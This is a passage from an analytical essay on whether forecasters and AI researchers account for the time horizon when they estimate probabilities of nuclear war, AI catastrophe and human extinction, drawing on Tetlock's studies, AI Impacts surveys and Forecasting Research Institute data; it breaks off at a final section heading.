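Other people may consider the period but miscalculate the risk. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. A forecaster who adds the yearly risks gets 100%, and one who averages them gets 1%. Tetlock and colleagues call the tendency to underestimate how fast risk accumulates "well-replicated", citing Fischhoff and colleagues (1993) and Tversky and Kahneman (1983).

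Bad arithmetic doesn't explain the Assad result well. Nobody gave the forecasters a monthly risk to build on, and if they had added up monthly risks, their probabilities would have grown too much with the length of the period, not too little. Averaging monthly risks would produce similar answers for different periods, but people can do that only after thinking about months. Arithmetic errors are a more plausible explanation when people have to extend a yearly figure, or their own answer for a shorter period, to a longer one.

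To distinguish people who can't compound a yearly risk from people who don't think about the period, an experimenter could ask some questions that state the yearly risk and some that don't. A respondent who is told the risk is 1% a year and answers 1% for a century can't compound it. A respondent who compounds a stated risk correctly, but gives the same probability for a decade and a century when no yearly risk is stated, probably hasn't thought about the period. Teaching compounding would help only the first respondent.

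Respondents may also have a different period in mind from the one in the question. Someone asked about Assad might think about how the current crisis will end, whether the period given is three months or six. Someone asked about AI might think of the next few decades, or the lifetimes of people they know.

Three months and six months are too close together to distinguish this explanation from substitution, since both might fall within what a person thinks of as the current crisis. Tetlock and Gardner's comparison between the next 24 hours and the next 24 months would work better. Someone thinking of "this crisis" would notice that 24 hours is too short for it to play out and give a lower probability for that period, while someone who only weighed the arguments for and against a collapse would give the same probability for both.

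### Experts asked about 5, 10 and 25 years

The long-range study by Tetlock and colleagues shows how people forecast when they can't overlook the length of a period. Tetlock collected forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some specialists and others highly educated generalists. By 2022, he and his colleagues could compare all the forecasts that covered up to 25 years with what had happened.

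In both years, the forecasters estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The declaration had to follow at least one verifiable test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether secession, war or negotiation would change a country's borders. All the forecasters were reminded that a cumulative probability can never fall as the period grows, and were asked to judge how quickly it would rise.

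The forecasts in this table combine the published averages for specialists and generalists.

| Horizon | New nuclear power: average forecast | New nuclear power: share that happened | Border change: average forecast | Border change: share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6% | 2% | 7% | 10% |
| 10 years | 10% | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| 25 years | 17% | 12% | 20% | 23% |

Extending the horizon from 5 years to 25 almost tripled the average probability for both subjects. Across all the questions, forecasters added about four percentage points between 5 and 10 years and another eight between 10 and 25, so they did not repeat the same number for every date. But the study asked each forecaster about several dates, and the reminder encouraged rising answers even more than that layout alone would have.

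To test whether the rise was large enough, Tetlock and colleagues calculated what each five-year answer would imply for the later dates if the hazard were constant. An answer of 20% for five years, for instance, would imply 36% for ten and 67% for 25. The actual answers differed from the implied ones by eight percentage points on average. Adding up the five-year risks instead fitted somewhat worse, with an average gap of ten points. Among forecasts that started at 10% or more, most of the later answers were lower than a constant hazard would imply.

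Tetlock and colleagues see this as a sign of anchoring. They acknowledge that the real hazard might not have been constant, but reject that possibility for 1997 to 2022. Their own data on borders give some reason to doubt that the hazard was constant. Of the 40 possible changes, four happened within five years, five within ten and nine within 25. At a constant hazard, four changes in the first five years would imply about 16 in 25 years. With so few events, chance could explain much of the difference. Some slowing is also normal when borders differ in risk, because the most fragile ones tend to change first.

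The test also penalizes forecasters who are unsure about the hazard, because their probabilities should level off sooner than the test expects. Someone who thinks a country's hazard is equally likely to be 40% per five years or zero should answer 20%, 32% and 46% for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years, while the test expects 20%, 36% and 67%.

The answer scale caused a distortion in the other direction. It had eleven steps, from 0 to 1 in tenths, and people had to answer zero if they thought the probability was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. Someone who thought the risk over five years was 4% had to answer zero, but at a constant hazard the risk over 25 years would be about 18%, which rounds to 20%. Under the test, this is too much growth, because zero compounded over any number of years is still zero.

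Tetlock and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. On nuclear proliferation, specialists scored 0.02 for five years, 0.03 for ten and 0.05 for 25, while non-specialists scored 0.03, 0.06 and 0.08. On borders, both groups scored 0.06, 0.07 and 0.15. All the ten-year and 25-year scores were better than those of an imaginary forecaster who knew in advance how often such events would happen and gave that frequency every time.

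An accurate forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster handled the time horizon well. For the 25-year period, the forecasters overestimated proliferation by about six percentage points, and this error would probably have been larger if their probabilities had risen more steeply with the length of the period. Tetlock and colleagues had anticipated that errors might cancel this way, because someone who starts too high can benefit from adjusting too little.

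They also argue that the proliferation specialists were more accurate and reasoned more coherently about time. The evidence for greater coherence is mixed. The specialists' answers were the closest to a constant hazard, but in a regression on the size of the gap, expertise made no significant difference. With only 4 specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

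### Nuclear war within a century

One question from 1997 resembles AI catastrophe more than the others do. The 34 forecasters gave probabilities that someone would use at least one nuclear weapon in combat, as more than a warning shot, within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. This had not happened since 1945, so they had no recent frequency from which to extrapolate. The table compares their average answers with what each group's ten-year figure would imply if the hazard were constant.

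| Horizon | Proliferation specialists | Same, at a constant hazard | Other forecasters | Same, at a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' averages stay close to what a constant hazard would produce over the whole century, while the other forecasters' averages rise far too slowly to fit one. The specialists' close match may be partly luck, because their group had only 11 members, who chose from a scale with steps of ten points. It therefore doesn't establish that the specialists understood how risk accumulates and the others didn't.

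The other forecasters' numbers may not show neglect, because those forecasters disagreed much more about the risk. In a hypothetical group where half the members put the ten-year risk at zero, three in ten put it at 10%, and two in ten put it at 50%, the average is 13%, as in the real group. If every member compounded their ten-year risk correctly, the average for 100 years would be about 40%, close to the 42% in the table.

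Forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was inherently fragile gave higher probabilities of nuclear war, and this relationship was stronger for longer periods. The correlation between seeing deterrence as robust and the stated probability was −0.55 for ten years, −0.68 for 25, −0.72 for 50 and −0.77 for 100. This fits the idea that people base their long-range probabilities on a fixed impression of how dangerous something is. The pattern could also arise because many of the ten-year answers were at or near zero, which leaves little variation for any opinion to explain.

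### When there is no base rate

Nuclear weapons had killed people before, but AI has never wiped out humanity. This lack of precedent could make people neglect the horizon more, because a base rate almost always covers a stated period. Tetlock says the Good Judgment Project's training encouraged people to start from comparison classes, meaning similar past cases. A forecaster who looks up how often regimes in Assad's position fell within a year only needs to adjust that figure to three months or six. This may be one reason superforecasters did better on the Assad question, although the experiment didn't test it.

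Without a past frequency to work from, forecasters have to rely more on arguments and impressions, which aren't tied to a period. Tetlock illustrates the limits of probability with the question of whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the Milky Way. He doesn't think he can give an answer much more precise than somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.9999. If a person is that uncertain about AI extinction, the difference between 50 and 100 years may seem too small to bother with. But even someone very unsure of the yearly risk can be sure that extinction is at least as likely within 100 years as within 50.

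AI forecasters also get little of the feedback that might correct a bad habit. Tetlock and colleagues point out that even for nuclear war, nobody can tell whether the true yearly risk between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear attack is about 28%, so the lack of an attack doesn't rule out that rate. And superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about much shorter periods. Tetlock reports that in the IARPA tournament they were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary participants were 80 days ahead. That record doesn't show that they know how much to raise a probability when the period is fifty years longer.

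For very rare events, Tetlock proposes checking whether a person's answers are coherent, since nobody can check whether they are accurate. His example is a person who gives the same probability of being paralysed in a car accident within the next week and within the next year. Equal answers imply that the other 51 weeks carry no risk, which few drivers believe. The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that such a person's judgment might not be optimal but "could still be pretty good". This is reasonable when both numbers are tiny, because neither can be far from the truth in absolute terms. Equal answers of 10% for an AI catastrophe within a decade and within a century are harder to defend, unless the respondent has a reason to think that the danger ends within the decade.

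However, the Assad experiment may in some ways exaggerate the problem for AI. Its longer period was only twice the length of the shorter one, whereas 2100 is more than eighteen times as far from 2026 as 2030 is. Forecasters who treat three and six months alike may still notice a difference that large. Many people also have an opinion about when advanced AI will arrive, which gives them a reason to treat 2030 and 2100 differently even without a base rate.

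The explanations predict different results when some AI researchers are asked about the next 100 years and others about all time. If respondents only weigh the arguments that AI is dangerous, the two groups should give about the same answers. If they think about the period but struggle with the arithmetic, the group with no time limit should give a higher average, though perhaps not high enough. If a question with no time limit makes people think only of their own lifetimes, the words "within the next 100 years" would lengthen the period they have in mind, and the group asked about a century would give the higher probability although its question covers less time.

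## AI researchers asked about a century or about all time

AI Impacts' survey of October 2023 appears to be the only large randomised test of how the time horizon affects stated probabilities of human extinction from AI. Researchers asked about all time gave an average probability 1.8 percentage points higher than those asked about the next 100 years. The median was 5% in both groups.

Near the end of the questionnaire, each respondent got one of three questions at random. About half were asked, with no time limit, for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. About a quarter got the same question with "within the next 100 years" at the end. The remaining quarter got a version with no time limit that replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The layout did not highlight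 these differences; Grace and colleagues added the bold type in their published table later.

| Wording | Respondents | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 points | 5% | 47% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 5% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI, no time limit | 661 | 19.4% | 26 points | 10% | 51% |

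Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took the survey, and they may be more or less worried about AI than the rest. This could make the answers too high or too low overall, but it has much less effect on the differences between the three groups, because each group contained the same kind of people.

### Is the gap in the means more than chance?

Individual answers to the undated question ranged from 0% to 100%, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which put the same question to 241 language models. With answers this spread out, two random groups would rarely have exactly the same mean even if the wording had no effect.

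The published standard deviations show how large a gap chance could produce. The standard error of the difference between the two means is:

√(23²/1,321 + 22.2²/655) = √(0.400 + 0.752) ≈ 1.07 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for the true gap is about −0.3 to 3.9 points, which is 1.96 standard errors either side of 1.8. If the extra five words made no difference, a gap of at least 1.8 points in either direction would still occur about 9% of the time, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level.

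The test should count a gap in either direction, because respondents don't always answer consistently, as their answers about inability to control AI show. Logically, the all-time figure can't be lower than the century figure, so one could argue for a one-sided test that counts only a higher all-time figure. The result just passes that test, at about 4.7%.

If the true gap is 1.8 points, the survey was also too small to detect it reliably. A study would need about 2,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. That is about 5,000 people in total, nearly twice as many as answered all three extinction questions combined.

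### Why the equal medians say little

Most readers will have seen this result reported as two identical medians. IFLScience, a popular science site, mistakenly gave the "mean prediction" as 5% for both questions. The median was 5% for both, and the means were about three times as high.

The medians agree largely because so many people answered 5% or close to it. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts considers the possibility that the survey lost some of its least worried respondents. It finds that the 45th percentile of the extinction answers, with the three wordings combined, is also 5%. In the undated group, 53% answered below 10%.

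When the median leaves that block, it jumps. In the group asked about inability to control AI, 51% answered 10% or more, compared with 47% in the undated group, and this four-point difference was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%. In the century group the share was 41%, six points lower than in the undated group, but the median did not change. Specifying the period and naming the cause therefore shifted answers by similar amounts, although only naming the cause changed the median.

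(The journal article describes these shares as people who gave "greater than 10%", while the preprint's chart has "10% or higher". The chart must be right. If 51% of a group had answered more than 10%, the group's median would have been above 10%.)

A second test, using the shares that Grace and colleagues report, is less consistent with the idea that respondents ignored the period. The six-point gap has a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 10.6 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

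Comparing medians, means and shares gives three chances to find a difference, so some caution is needed. But Grace and colleagues used the 10% threshold throughout their discussion of extreme outcomes, so nobody picked it to make the horizon look important. Even after tripling the 1% to allow for three comparisons, the result is below 5%.

The two tests can disagree because they depend on different respondents. If six respondents in a hundred lowered their answer from 10% to 5%, the mean would fall by only 0.3 points, or by 0.6 if they went to zero. Most of the gap in the means must therefore come from respondents with much higher answers, and a few of them can shift the result. Counting how many people reach 10% removes most of that noise because it ignores how far above 10% they go, but for the same reason it misses any change between 20% and 90%.

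The published ranges don't suggest a large difference between the two groups' higher answers. The middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points in the undated group and 19.9 in the century group. The lower end of each span must lie between zero and the median, so the upper end lies between 19% and 24% in the undated group and between 19.9% and 24.9% in the century group. The upper end is probably 20% in both groups.

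The century group was somewhat less likely than the group given no time limit to answer 10% or more, and its mean was probably a little lower. This is also evidence against the suggestion that people given no time limit think only of their own lifetimes. If they did, the century group should have given higher answers.

### A narrower question with a higher answer

The question about inability to control AI covers fewer catastrophes than the undated question. It excludes, for example, a government using perfectly obedient AI to subjugate everyone else permanently. Every catastrophe it covers would also count as one caused by AI advances, so the probabilities given in response should have been no higher than those for the undated question.

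They were higher, by 3.2 points on average, with a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 5.5. The 2022 round had the same pattern, with a mean of 20.5% for inability to control AI and 15.7% for the undated question, although those groups had only 162 and 149 members. (AI Impacts did not ask about 100 years in 2022.)

This resembles the error in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's flood question, where a flood with a vivid cause can seem more likely than a flood of any kind. "Future AI advances" is vague, while losing control of a machine is a familiar story, so respondents may have judged how plausible the story seemed. More charitably, some people may have read the awkward sentence as asking how likely extinction would be if humans could not control advanced AI. That probability could reasonably be higher.

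Another question, which nearly every respondent answered, produced an even larger discrepancy. Grace and colleagues told people to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity "in the long run", from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. Unless respondents expected AI to destroy humanity before it reached that level, they should have given an extremely bad outcome at least as high a probability as they gave in the undated extinction question. The mean was 9%, about seven points lower. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes probably lowered the number.

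The time horizon had a smaller effect than the answer format or naming a cause. Changing the format moved the mean by about seven points, naming a cause moved it by about three, and limiting the question to the years through 2123 moved it by about two. This doesn't prove that two points is too little, but it means small details of a question can easily hide an effect of the time horizon or be mistaken for one.

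### From a century to all time

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in the *FAQ* that the median researcher puts the risk of extinction at 5% or more whichever of the three wordings is used. If a randomly chosen part of the group puts at least 5% on extinction within 100 years, she reasons, then the whole group presumably puts at least 5% on it for all time. Other randomly chosen parts gave medians of at least 5% for all time and for a more specific version of the problem.

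A consistent person's probability of extinction over all time must be at least as high as their probability of extinction within a century, and the same is true of medians. If at least half of all researchers put 5% or more on extinction within a century, those researchers must also put at least 5% on it for all time, so the all-time median is at least 5% too. Because researchers were randomly assigned to the groups, the century group's answers can be used to estimate what all the researchers would have said about a century.

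This reasoning assumes that respondents' answers are consistent, and the answers to the inability-to-control question cast doubt on that. Their median was 10%, which by the same reasoning implies a median of at least 10% for the broader question about AI advances in general. The group that answered the broader question had a median of 5%. Its mean was also lower, at 16.2% compared with 19.4%. Unless many respondents misread the question, reasoning from a narrow question to a broad one wrongly predicted their answers here, the only case where the survey's answers clearly contradict it.

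Grace's own conclusion still stands, because it doesn't depend on the inference. The undated group answered the all-time question directly, and its median was 5%. The inference adds a claim about what the century group's members are committed to, which most of them would probably accept if someone pointed it out. In the questions on when AI will reach various milestones, Grace and colleagues asked for several dates or probabilities side by side, and 196 of the 2,778 participants gave at least one set of answers in which the probability fell as time went on. The team treated those sets as errors and removed them. About 93% of participants made no such mistake, so the great majority know that an event can't be less likely to happen by a later date than by an earlier one, at least when they can see the numbers together.

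But "at least 5%" is only a minimum, and it doesn't indicate how far above 5% the all-time answer should be. If respondents neglected the period, they would misjudge that difference.

### Two explanations for the same answers

Taken at face value, the means imply that 14.4 of the 16.2 percentage points of all-time risk, or 89%, fall within the first century. Allowing for random variation, the share after 2123 could be anywhere from zero to a little under a quarter.

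One explanation is that most respondents ignored the time period and judged only how dangerous AI seemed. The slightly lower estimates in the century group would then come from the minority who noticed the time limit.

The other explanation is that respondents considered the period and expect nearly all of the danger within a century. That is reasonable if they think the risk lies in the arrival of advanced AI. The combined forecast in the same survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, which leaves more than 75 years of the century for a catastrophe to follow. The imaginary respondent whose risk depended entirely on arrival gave 8% by 2100 and 9% for all time, so the first figure is also 89% of the second.

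The averages fit both explanations and mixtures of the two equally well. Suppose two-thirds of researchers ignore the period and average 16.2% whichever question they are asked. The remaining third also average 16.2% for all time, but they think carefully and place a third of that risk after 2123, so they average 10.8% for the century. The century average for everyone is then 14.4%, as in the survey. Because each person gave only one answer, these results would look the same as those from a group in which everyone thinks carefully and places a ninth of the risk after 2123.

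The results rule out a constant risk of 5% per century as a common view among respondents who took "all time" literally. The cumulative risk would reach 40% after 1,000 years and keep rising toward certainty, unless something else ended humanity first. If the typical researcher had believed this and worked out what it implied, the undated median would have been far above 5%. Researchers either expect the danger to fade or did not think about the distant future, and the survey contains no question that would show which.

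Asking about the next 10 years would distinguish the explanations much better. If respondents ignore the period, the mean for 10 years should be close to 14%. If they are thinking about when the danger will come, it should be far lower. Even if everyone expected a third of the century's risk in its first decade, the mean would fall to about 5%. That gap of nearly ten points would be easy to detect. With about 100 people in each group, it would be three standard errors from zero, assuming answers as widely spread as those for 100 years.

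If the 10-year answers were close to 14%, they would be very hard to explain except as neglect of the time horizon, since they would imply that almost all the danger of the coming century falls in its first decade. A much lower figure would be less conclusive. It would show that researchers distinguish a decade from a century, which would make it more believable that they also meant what they said about a century and all time. But they could still have taken both "100 years" and "ever" to mean "eventually".

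### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts asked researchers the extinction questions again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that answers to the undated question had a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. Across all three wordings, the mean answer from 1,489 people was 18.2%, and 51% answered 10% or more.

The median's rise from 5% to 10% is another large jump produced by a small shift in answers. The mean for the undated question rose by only 2.1 points, and the share of people at 10% or more across all three wordings went from about 47% to 51%. The time horizon doesn't explain the change, because the undated question covered all future time in both 2023 and 2024. Researchers may have become more worried, or a slightly different group may have answered, since only 10% of those invited did so in 2024.

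Portfolio gives no separate figure for the 100-year wording, so it can only be estimated roughly from the combined mean. If AI Impacts divided respondents as it did in 2023, with half on the undated question and a quarter on each of the others, the other two wordings must have averaged about 18.1%. If the question about inability to control AI again averaged 3.2 points more than the undated question, its mean would be 21.5% and the 100-year mean would be about 14.7%. The gap between a century and all time would then be 3.6 points, twice as large as in 2023. If naming the cause made no difference this time, the same calculation gives 17.9% for 100 years and a gap of less than half a point.

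The actual figure would be useful even though the 2024 groups are smaller. If respondents were divided in the same way and their answers had a similar spread, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.4 points for 2024 alone but under 0.9 for the two rounds combined. The combined estimate would be just precise enough to distinguish a gap of 1.8 points from zero.

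## Forecasters asked for 2030, 2050 and 2100 together

AI Impacts asked each researcher in its survey about a single time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute asks forecasters about 2030, 2050 and 2100 together, and these forecasters' estimates rise steeply with the date. In 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100. The second probability is more than 200 times the first, though the period is less than ten times as long.

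### The tournament of 2022

These figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity among the 169 participants. They revised their forecasts in teams over four stages and wrote down their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

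Participants in the tournament gave probabilities of AI catastrophe and AI extinction for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and AI extinction as AI wiping out humanity or reducing it to fewer than 5,000 people.

| Median answer, October 2022 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
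| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' medians come from 88 people, more than the headcount of 80. The AI experts' medians come from 30 people for catastrophe and 29 for extinction.

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, so the three horizons cover about 8, 28 and 78 years if each runs to the end of the year named. The next table converts the medians into a yearly hazard for each period, assuming the risk is spread evenly within it.

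| Implied yearly hazard | Until 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.000012% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.0024% | 0.054% | 0.039% |

The hazard rises after 2030, about thirtyfold in the superforecasters' catastrophe figures and almost sixfold in the experts'. It then falls somewhat after 2050, except in the superforecasters' extinction figures, where it rises again, almost fivefold. Scope insensitivity would instead make the hazard drop to zero after the first date.

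A jump after 2030 makes sense if the danger depends on AI that did not exist in 2022 and was unlikely to exist by 2030. The teams' written explanations suggest that many participants thought this way. Hadshar lists two core arguments about AI risk from those explanations, one over whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in the period in question and the other over whether it would have any plausible means of killing so many people. One team wrote about the logistical difficulty of killing some eight billion people "within 78 years or less", so its members had evidently considered the time left until 2100 as well as how dangerous AI seemed.

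The median forecast for extinction also rises relative to the median for catastrophe at later dates. Among superforecasters, the extinction median is 1% of the catastrophe median by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. Among experts, it is 6%, 22% and 25%. Participants apparently expected later AI to be more capable of killing all humans, even though they are spread across every continent.

### The panel of 2026

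The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI catastrophe again in the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel launched in 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the catastrophe as an AI-related disaster that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, nearly the same definition as in 2022.

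Bloomberg reported the overall medians, and the Greek news site insider.gr summarizes its account. The institute's own report gives the experts' medians under two assumptions, slow and rapid AI progress. At all three dates, Bloomberg's figure for experts falls between those two medians, as it should.

| AI catastrophe, spring 2026 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, median | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
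| Experts, implied yearly hazard since the previous date | 0.066% | 0.086% | 0.062% |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Superforecasters, implied yearly hazard since the previous date | 0.022% | 0.039% | 0.031% |

The experts' medians are close to what a constant hazard would produce. At the rate implied by their 0.3% for the first four and a half years, the probability would reach 1.6% by 2050 and 4.8% by 2100, and their medians are 2% and 5%. The match is partly luck, because people answer in round numbers. A median of 4% for 2100 would have lowered the hazard between 2050 and 2100 to about 0.04% a year, and a median of 6% would have raised it to about 0.08%. But rounding of this size would not make the experts' answers the same for all three dates.

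A constant hazard is still a surprising belief about AI. Experts who think the danger will come with much more advanced systems should put less risk per year on the next few years than on the decades after, as the experts of 2022 did. Those who expect such systems within a few years should put more on the near future. Medians that imply a nearly constant hazard could come from a mixture of these views, or from people who had no view about timing and raised their number in proportion to the years.

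The yearly figures help compare the panel with people who use another horizon. Insider.gr reports that in September 2026 the head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly, that is more than 1% a year, at least 12 times the median expert's yearly figure in any of the three periods, even though the panel was forecasting a much less severe event.

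The panel also answered a question about smaller disasters, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Asked when it would happen if it happened at all, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly 16% by 2031, 31% by 2035 and 62% by 2050, which works out to a 3% to 5% chance each year if none has happened yet.

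### From 2022 to 2026

Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%. The time left until the end of 2030 had shrunk from about eight years to four and a half, so the implied yearly risk rose even more, about eighteenfold. Their median for 2100 barely changed, from 2.13% to 2.4%.

The 2030 figure grew much more in relative terms than the 2100 figure, but it rose by only 0.09 percentage points, while the 2100 figure rose by 0.27. Because the probabilities are cumulative, the 2100 figure includes the increase in risk before 2030. The risk assigned to the later periods changed little. The difference between the superforecasters' medians for 2030 and 2050 was 0.72 points in 2022 and 0.78 in 2026. The difference between their medians for 2050 and 2100 was 1.40 points in 2022 and 1.52 in 2026.

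Superforecasters had good reasons to revise the near-term figure. They finished their 2022 forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in the following years AI systems became far more capable than many had expected. These developments should also have affected their estimates of the risk after 2030. If advanced AI is coming sooner, some of the danger should move from later decades into this one, and if it is more dangerous than people thought, all the figures should rise.

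The change may also come from differences in who answered. Hadshar gives separate medians for the fifth of the tournament's superforecasters who best predicted other participants' answers. These 16 people had a median of 0.001% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, a tenth of the figure for all superforecasters. Their median for 2100 was 1.82%, only 15% lower than the full group's. Choosing different superforecasters can therefore change the 2030 figure tenfold and barely change the 2100 figure, even when they all answer the same question in the same month. The figures changed in this same pattern between 2022 and 2026.

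Medians this small are unstable for two reasons. People who think an event is very unlikely disagree widely about how unlikely it is. In 2022, the AI experts' answers on extinction by 2030 ranged over about ten orders of magnitude. Forecasters also like round numbers, and 0.01% and 0.1% are adjacent on a scale from one in a million to one in ten. A tenfold rise may therefore be a single step between round numbers, like the jump from 5% to 10% in AI Impacts' surveys.

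The experts' medians moved in the other direction. Between 2022 and 2026, their median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 12% to 5%, and by 2050 from 5% to 2%. Their median for 2030 went from 0.35% to 0.3%, which implies a higher risk per year because fewer years remained. AI experts as a whole probably did not become so much less worried about the long run while systems were improving this fast.

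A better explanation is that the institute asked different experts. The tournament had about 30 AI experts. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote its report as saying that about 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI. They also say that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The 2026 panel is much broader and includes economists, policy specialists and AI company staff as well as computer scientists.

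The conditions also differed. The 2022 participants spent months on their forecasts and could earn money for persuading others, while the panel answers a regular survey. This probably matters less than who was asked, since Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the tournament did not materially change either side's views.

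Comparing 2022 with 2026 therefore gives little information about how the same people's estimates changed. But both groups of superforecasters and both groups of experts gave much higher probabilities for later dates, which a change of panel can't explain.

### What the layout can explain

Everyone in these studies could see that the question had three dates, and that layout encourages people to give higher probabilities for later dates. The tournament's call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, also advertised questions about the short term, the medium term and the long term (30 years or more).

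Asking for the three dates together could explain why the probabilities rise, but it doesn't indicate how large the rise should be. The tournament's questions about other dangers offer a useful comparison because the same superforecasters answered them for the same dates.

| Superforecasters' medians, 2022 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Increase from 2030 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 8 times |
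| Extinction from natural causes | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% | 11 times |
| Natural catastrophe | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 19 times |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 74 times |
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 213 times |
| AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 3,800 times |

Natural threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are the best test, because their hazard should hardly change within a century. The period to 2100 was 9.6 times as long as the period to 2030, so the probability should be about 9.6 times as high. The superforecasters' median for extinction from natural causes rose 11-fold. Their figures for a nuclear catastrophe are also close to a constant hazard, under which a probability of 0.50% by 2030 would rise to 1.7% by 2050 and 4.7% by 2100. The non-specialists Tetlock questioned about nuclear war in 1997 gave averages that rose much more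 slowly than a constant hazard would imply.

The increases differ between dangers by a factor of more than 400, and the largest are for AI, the only danger on the list that most participants expected to come from technology that did not exist yet. If the layout alone had pushed the answers up, the increases should have been similar for every danger. The differences are good evidence that superforecasters who see several dates think about when each danger would arise.

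Some of the growth in the table is also hard to justify. The chance of a natural catastrophe rises 19-fold, which implies that hazards such as volcanoes will become twice as dangerous after 2030. The chance of nuclear extinction rises 74-fold, although the chance of nuclear catastrophe rises only eightfold. Larger arsenals might explain part of the difference, but with medians as low as one in 100,000, some of it may be noise. Seeing the dates together may also have led some people to exaggerate the contrast between them.

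The briefing material could have made the AI figures in particular rise more steeply with the time horizon. It mentioned the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century, and a similar one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Hadshar lists as 5% by 2070. These gave participants well-known starting points for the later dates. With no such number for 2030, they may have worked down from the later ones or chosen something tiny. But the superforecasters can't have relied much on either estimate, because their own figure for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, far below both.

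The evidence is weakest on the level of the answers, because it can't show what a separate group would have said if asked only about 2100. People who have just written 0.0001% for 2030 may see 0.38% for 2100 as a large increase. People asked only about 2100 might start from their general impression of AI and write 5%, and the same impression might produce 3% if the question were only about 2030. The gap between single-date answers could therefore be proportionally much smaller than the gap in the tournament.

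Estimates of tiny probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the institute's survey of the public for the same project, people who estimated the chance of extinction as odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave a median about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity under its announcement, expected a smaller effect on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and on experts, who mostly had considered views already. Even so, a change of format that can move the public's median this much could easily outweigh the effect of the time horizon.

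The institute could test whether showing the three dates together affects the answers by asking one random third of its respondents only about 2030, another third only about 2050 and the rest only about 2100, then comparing their answers with those of people who saw all three dates. If the single-date medians rose as steeply, showing the dates together would not explain the increase. If they were 1%, 2% and 3%, most of the growth in the current figures would depend on respondents seeing the dates together.

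### Whose medians these are

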